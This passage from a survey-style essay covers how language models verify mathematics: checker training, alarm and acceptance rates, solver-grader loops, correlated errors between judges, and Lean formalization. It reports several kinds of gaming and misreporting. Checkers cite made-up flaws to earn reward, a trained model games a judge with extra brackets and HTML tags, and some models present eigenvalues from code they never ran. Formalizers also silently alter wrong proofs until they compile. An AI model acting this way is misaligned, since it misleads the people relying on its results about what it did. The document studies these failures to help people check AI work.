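| Claude Opus 5, for comparison | 80.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 84.5 |

Training the model to solve problems raised its accuracy on that kind of problem from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its checking stayed the same or got slightly worse. Using the Lean labels to train it to check helped on three of the four tests. This is the clearest evidence that solving and checking can develop separately, at least in a small model.

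Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. Before training, the model scored below 50% on Hard2Verify, worse than guessing, presumably because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Part of its gain may therefore come from learning the right answer format. Some labels are also doubtful. Claude Opus 5 examined 60 steps from the two largest classes of supposed mathematical errors and judged 26 sound, so the trained model may have learned some of Lean's strictness along with the mathematics.

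The gain on IMO-GradingBench, which has human grades, is therefore more convincing, but it had limited practical use. When choosing one proof from 16, the trained checker picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared the same two kinds of training in Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. They then measured how accurately each version judged another model's solutions:

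| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve checking. Results from the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's checking improved almost as much from training in solving as from training in checking. The separation between the two skills may therefore weaken as models grow, but the evidence for this comes from only one model.

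Training models to check answers also made them better at solving problems. The models trained only to judge their own answers solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and the 7-billion-parameter model used a quarter as many tokens. The two skills therefore overlap more than the results of *LeanPRM* alone would suggest.

A shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation either. Chen and colleagues produced their checking labels by comparing the model's answers with reference answers, which is also how solving is normally rewarded. Developers could therefore have trained checking all along on problems that have reference answers.

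Training on proofs requires more complex rewards. Shao and colleagues first trained a checker on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The checker could get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing made-up flaws, so they trained a second model to judge whether the alleged flaws were real. After this, the second model's average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores remained as accurate as before.

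The researchers then rewarded a proof-writing model for judging its own work honestly. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the model writes a worthless proof, it earns nothing for calling the proof perfect but 0.24 for correctly identifying the faults. A perfect proof that it recognises as perfect earns 1. With many attempts and checks per problem, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90.

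Other attempts have had mixed results. Mahdavi and colleagues rewarded models only for the verdict and concluded that the gain came mainly from better calibration rather than better mathematical reasoning. Kong and colleagues also rewarded the reasons and improved detection. Evidently, both the content of the reward and the skill it targets matter.

Training may have neglected refutation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, say that AI research in mathematics has focused almost entirely on proving. They create practice problems by removing a condition from a known theorem. For example, a continuous function on an interval that includes its endpoints is always bounded. Without the endpoints this is false, since 1/*x* is continuous between 0 and 1 but grows without limit near 0. The model has to find such a counterexample and prove in Lean that it works, so a program can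 check the answer.

A program can check the calculations in a mathematical model of a real situation, but not whether the assumptions are reasonable or the validation convincing. If the training explanation is right, language models should therefore be weak at validation, which fits their low scores for result analysis in the modelling contest. But the language models in that contest couldn't run their code, which would have lowered those scores anyway.

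Training could also explain why models of similar ability differ so much in how strictly they check proofs. On AdvancedMathBench, Claude Opus 4.8 rarely objected to a proof, while GPT-5.5 objected often. The logic of proof can't explain this difference, because it is the same for every model. Changing the prompt or answer format could make a model much stricter, which a fixed limit of the architecture wouldn't explain. But developers don't publish enough about these models' training for anyone to trace the differences to particular rewards.

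## Which outputs to trust, and how far

A model's success at one mathematical task is weak evidence of its ability at another. On the 31 doctoral-level problems that Kong and colleagues used to test both checking and proving, the best checker, GLM-5.2, ranked only seventh at proving.

Fluent working is also poor evidence that a model carried out the steps correctly. Some models presented eigenvalues as the output of a program they had never run. Even a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound working. Nusrat found that two mistakes in GPT-6 Luna's beam calibrations offset each other closely enough to keep the result within the tolerance. Leaving out either of two required corrections never changed the result of a full calibration enough for it to be marked wrong.

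Each output therefore needs its own check. How reliable the check's result is depends partly on how often the work being checked is wrong.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that a share π of the items a checker receives contain an error. It flags a share *D* of those, which comes to π*D* of all items. It also flags a share *F* of the sound ones, or (1 − π)*F* of all items. The share of alarms that point to a real error is therefore:

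π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

In MedPhysBench, the five best checkers caught at least 96.7% of the errors and rejected at most 4% of the correct work. If a checker with exactly those rates were given 10,000 calculations, of which 1% were wrong, it would flag about 97 of the 100 wrong ones and 396 of the 9,900 right ones, so only about 20% of the flagged calculations would be wrong. If 30% of the calculations were wrong, it would flag 2,901 wrong ones and 280 right ones, and about 91% of the flagged calculations would be wrong. At an error rate of about 4%, half of the flagged calculations would be wrong.

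Benchmarks can be misleading here because they contain so many errors. Half of the items in MedPhysBench's checks were wrong, and at that rate 96% of the same checker's alarms would be real. Errors are rare in clinical checks, so a smaller share of its alarms would be real there.

The result also depends heavily on *F*, which is hard to measure when it is small. If 1% of the work is wrong, a model that raised no false alarms on 150 correct results could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of 2%, and then only about a third of its alarms would be real. For checks of a bare result at the same 1% error rate, Nusrat estimates that the share of alarms that would be real ranges from 20% to 100% across the five best models, with cautious lower limits of only 10% to 28%. The estimates for the other seven models are 9% or less.

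### What an acceptance is worth

The same reasoning gives the chance that an accepted item is correct:

(1 − π)(1 − *F*) / [(1 − π)(1 − *F*) + π(1 − *D*)]

The next table applies this to the calculation checker above and to two models' rates for proofs on AdvancedMathBench. It shows the percentage of accepted items that are correct.

| Checker | 1% wrong beforehand | 30% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
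| No check | 99 | 70 | 10 |
| Calculation checker | 99.97 | 98.5 | 76 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh on proofs | 99.7 | 87 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on proofs | 99.4 | 78 | 15 |

When only 1% of the work is wrong, an item is almost certainly correct even before it is checked, so acceptance adds little confidence. If 90% is wrong, as may happen with attempts at open problems, most proofs that either model accepts are still wrong.

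Expressing the chance of an error as odds separates the value of the check from the quality of the work. An acceptance divides the odds of an error by (1 − *F*)/(1 − *D*), which is about 29 for the calculation checker, 3 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. An alarm multiplies the odds by *D*/*F*, which is about 24, 3.5 and 10.5 for the same checkers, respectively.

These numbers apply only to work similar to the tests. Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard to judge, so both models would probably do better on ordinary proofs. The checkers in MedPhysBench would probably do worse on subtle errors, because most of the errors there were large.

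### Revising a proof until a grader accepts it

The formulas also assume that the checker judges each item once. In many systems, however, a solver writes a proof, a grader lists its faults, and the solver revises it until the grader accepts it. The solver and grader are often the same model.

This gives a wrong proof many chances to pass. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 26.7% of the flawed proofs on AdvancedMathBench. If a solver kept submitting flawed versions and the grader accepted each one independently at that rate, at least one of the first ten would pass more than 95% of the time. Real verdicts on successive versions aren't independent. But each revision responds to the grader's objections, so it may remove the flaws the grader can detect and leave the rest.

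*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "cognitive well" for the case where a loop of solving and grading settles on a wrong solution that both solver and grader treat as essentially correct. The paper cites an evaluation of an earlier system on 30 olympiad-style problems. The system could restart up to 100 times per problem, until its own grader gave a solution full marks in five separate calls. It produced such a solution for 28 problems, but a grader that could compare them with a human solution marked most of them completely wrong.

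When Dang and colleagues ran the earlier system themselves, it accepted solutions to only 15 of the problems, and an automatic grader with reference solutions gave 14 of them full marks. This fits the idea that systems accept more wrong proofs when they search for a long time, but it is only one run, and the automatic grader misses some errors.

The remaining solution included an admission that it proved two partial results but not the final step. The system's grader accepted this solution in six of 20 further checks, but never after Dang and colleagues deleted the admission. They conclude that the admission had led the grader to check only whether the partial results were true.

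Their own system tests each doubtful claim in a proof by giving the claim, and separately its negation, to a copy of the model that has not seen the proof. If the copy proves the negation, the solver can abandon that approach. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 55% on the 30 problems, compared with 34.3% for a version without this step that could use at least as many tokens.

The evidence that the surrounding proof misleads the model is weaker. Dang and colleagues retested 73 claims with and without the original attempts. The model settled 30 without them and 25 with them. They emphasise the 20 claims that the model settled only without the attempts, but it settled 15 others only with them, so much of the change could be random variation between runs.

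A grader that decides when a model stops searching for a solution should be strict, because wrongly passing a bad solution ends the search, while wrongly failing a good one only leads to another round. On 1,000 solutions marked by people, one strict grader passed 17% of the inadequate ones, compared with 32% for the benchmark's standard automatic grader. It also failed 26% of the good ones, compared with 6% for the standard grader, and matched the human marks much less often.

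Using a model's verdicts as a training signal can go wrong in the same way. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small model judged answers to school mathematics problems. Without a safeguard, the scores it gave rose sharply, but accuracy on the test problems peaked early. The model being trained had learned to get undeserved scores by adding extra brackets and HTML tags.

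### When checkers share errors

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two checkers both accept as:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% and their errors are independent, only 1% of false claims pass both checkers. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% pass both.

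Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on simple true-or-false claims, such as which of two numbers is larger, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example above, moving from the first correlation to the second would lower joint acceptance from 4.2% to 3.3%. In their data, joint acceptance was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, but a second way of reading the verdicts gave a higher rate across families than within them. Choosing a more accurate checker therefore matters more in this setting than choosing one from another family.

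Model family matters more when one model checks another's solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Filtering answers helped most when the solver and checker came from different families and least when they were the same model. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

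Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of solutions from two older model families.

Models from different companies can still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to general questions. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By a standard formula, three such judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones (3/(1 + 2 × 0.56)). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

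Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this correlation. When the key is wrong, three good judges will all appear to make the same error. With so few errors, even a handful of such cases would raise the correlation noticeably.

Adding weaker models may not make a majority vote more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined five small open models with six frontier models, the group provided more independent information than the three judges above, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three.

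Asking separately about a claim and its opposite can expose some shared errors. A model that accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" must be wrong about one of them, which is clear even without an answer key. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their yes-or-no answers. It can't expose a model that consistently gives the wrong answer, accepting the false claim and rejecting its opposite.

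### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean checks that every step of a formal proof follows from the definitions and axioms. Such a proof is close to Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each an axiom or derived from earlier ones. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit a paper with proofs written strictly in Hilbert's system.

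If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps and no added axioms, the formal theorem holds. But the formal theorem may differ from the one its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers. If income and costs are written as natural numbers, the false claim that income minus costs is never negative becomes a true theorem.

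In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) measured how well different checks detect such mismatches, using 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements. The mismatches included missing conditions and phrases such as "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order. Checking that the formal statement was well formed caught 41.2% of the mismatches, and asking a language model to compare the two statements caught 63.3%. Their own method works out what the original statement should and should not imply, then tests whether the formal version agrees. It caught 89.6% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 3% of the good translations.

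Some mismatches between a theorem and its formal version are easy to miss. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a theorem meant to cover both real and complex vector spaces. Its formal version in a published dataset covers only complex ones, and any later theorem that builds on that version could inherit the restriction.

A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof it was translated from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model used the right factors instead, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and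 Lean accepted the result.

They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean proof also replaces another bound with a different one, which it proves by a different argument.

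Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The differences therefore don't matter to someone who needs only the main theorem, but someone who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives can't rely on the Lean code for it.

These differences arise because the model's task is usually to produce any proof that Lean accepts. If the original argument contains an error, the model has to change the argument to succeed. *LeanSide* (2026) found this pattern in a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). The unfaithful translations of incorrect steps had often corrected the student's mistake to make the Lean code compile.

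Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. That rules out a translator that always works, but it doesn't prevent people from checking one particular theorem.

A reader can check a formal statement with a procedure that *AIProver* (2026) gives to a model. The reader matches each clause of the original theorem to the part of the formal statement that expresses it, then looks for anything in the formal statement that the original doesn't contain, such as an extra condition. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) also warns against conditions that nothing can satisfy, since any conclusion about an empty set of cases is true. Trying to prove the negation, as in *FaithformBench* (2026), can reveal that a formal statement is false, but not that it is a true statement with a different meaning from the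 original.

### Matching the check to the output

The next table matches common outputs to checks:

| Output | Check | Main cost | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Recompute it in software | Writing a short program | Formula or inputs |
| Claimed flaw with a counterexample | Work through the counterexample | Often minutes | Whether the flaw matters |
| Claimed gap in a proof | Try to prove and disprove the missing claim separately | Model fees and reading time | Neither attempt may succeed |
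| Model of a real situation | Compare its assumptions and units with the situation | Time of someone who knows the situation | Assumptions nobody questioned |
| Lean proof | Compare the formal statement with the original | Expert reading time | The written proof |
| "No errors found" | Use a different kind of check | Depends on the check | Whatever both checks miss |

Recomputing a result works best when the program doesn't repeat the model's interpretation of the problem. Writing a second program for MedPhysBench revealed five questions that allowed more than one reasonable method. But both programs followed the same specification, and Nusrat found the mistake about radiation shielding only after comparing the code with published examples and reading the official report. A new program should therefore be tested on a published example with a known answer.

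Software can also check units reliably. In Nusrat's tests, the marking program accepted the right answer in an equivalent unit all 7,334 times and rejected it in an incompatible unit all 8,234 times.

Having a model check calculations costs little, but investigating its alarms may take a long time. GPT-6.1 Sol's run of 1,200 calculations and checks cost $5.50, or less than half a cent per item. On 10,000 calculations with 1% wrong, the checker in the first example would raise about 493 alarms. If each took ten minutes to investigate, going through them all would take about 82 hours and find 97 real errors.

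When a model reports an error, a counterexample makes the report much quicker to check. Castillo-Ramirez confirmed one in minutes. An objection without a counterexample deserves more caution, because mathematical objections were the least reliable kind in the audit of AI peer reviewers. If a model claims that an argument has a gap, the user can ask for a proof of the missing claim, and of its negation, in new conversations. Dang and colleagues' full system automates this and cost about $9 per olympiad problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

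Software can't determine which assumptions are right for a model of a real situation. To design the walls of a radiotherapy room, for example, a physicist needs the fraction of the machine's workload delivered with the beam pointing in a given range of directions. For radiation scattered by the patient, the official report's formula sets this fraction to 1, but its worked examples at a scattering angle of 30° use 1/4. In Nusrat's generated cases at that angle, using 1/4 made the final barrier 4.8% to 27.9% thinner. A program will compute either thickness correctly, but choosing between them requires knowing how the hospital uses the machine.

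Comparing a formal proof with its written version by hand can take much longer than reading the theorem alone, and Bastounis and colleagues describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra identified each of their two Navier–Stokes differences in just over three minutes, but they had told it which result to examine. A model can therefore help find differences, which a person can then confirm in the text and code.

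A report of "no errors found" is hardest to interpret when nobody knows what fraction of errors the checker catches in that kind of work. One way to estimate this is to plant known errors in similar material, but a small test leaves considerable uncertainty. A checker that finds all 30 planted errors could still miss nearly 10% of errors like them, and the test provides no information about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.
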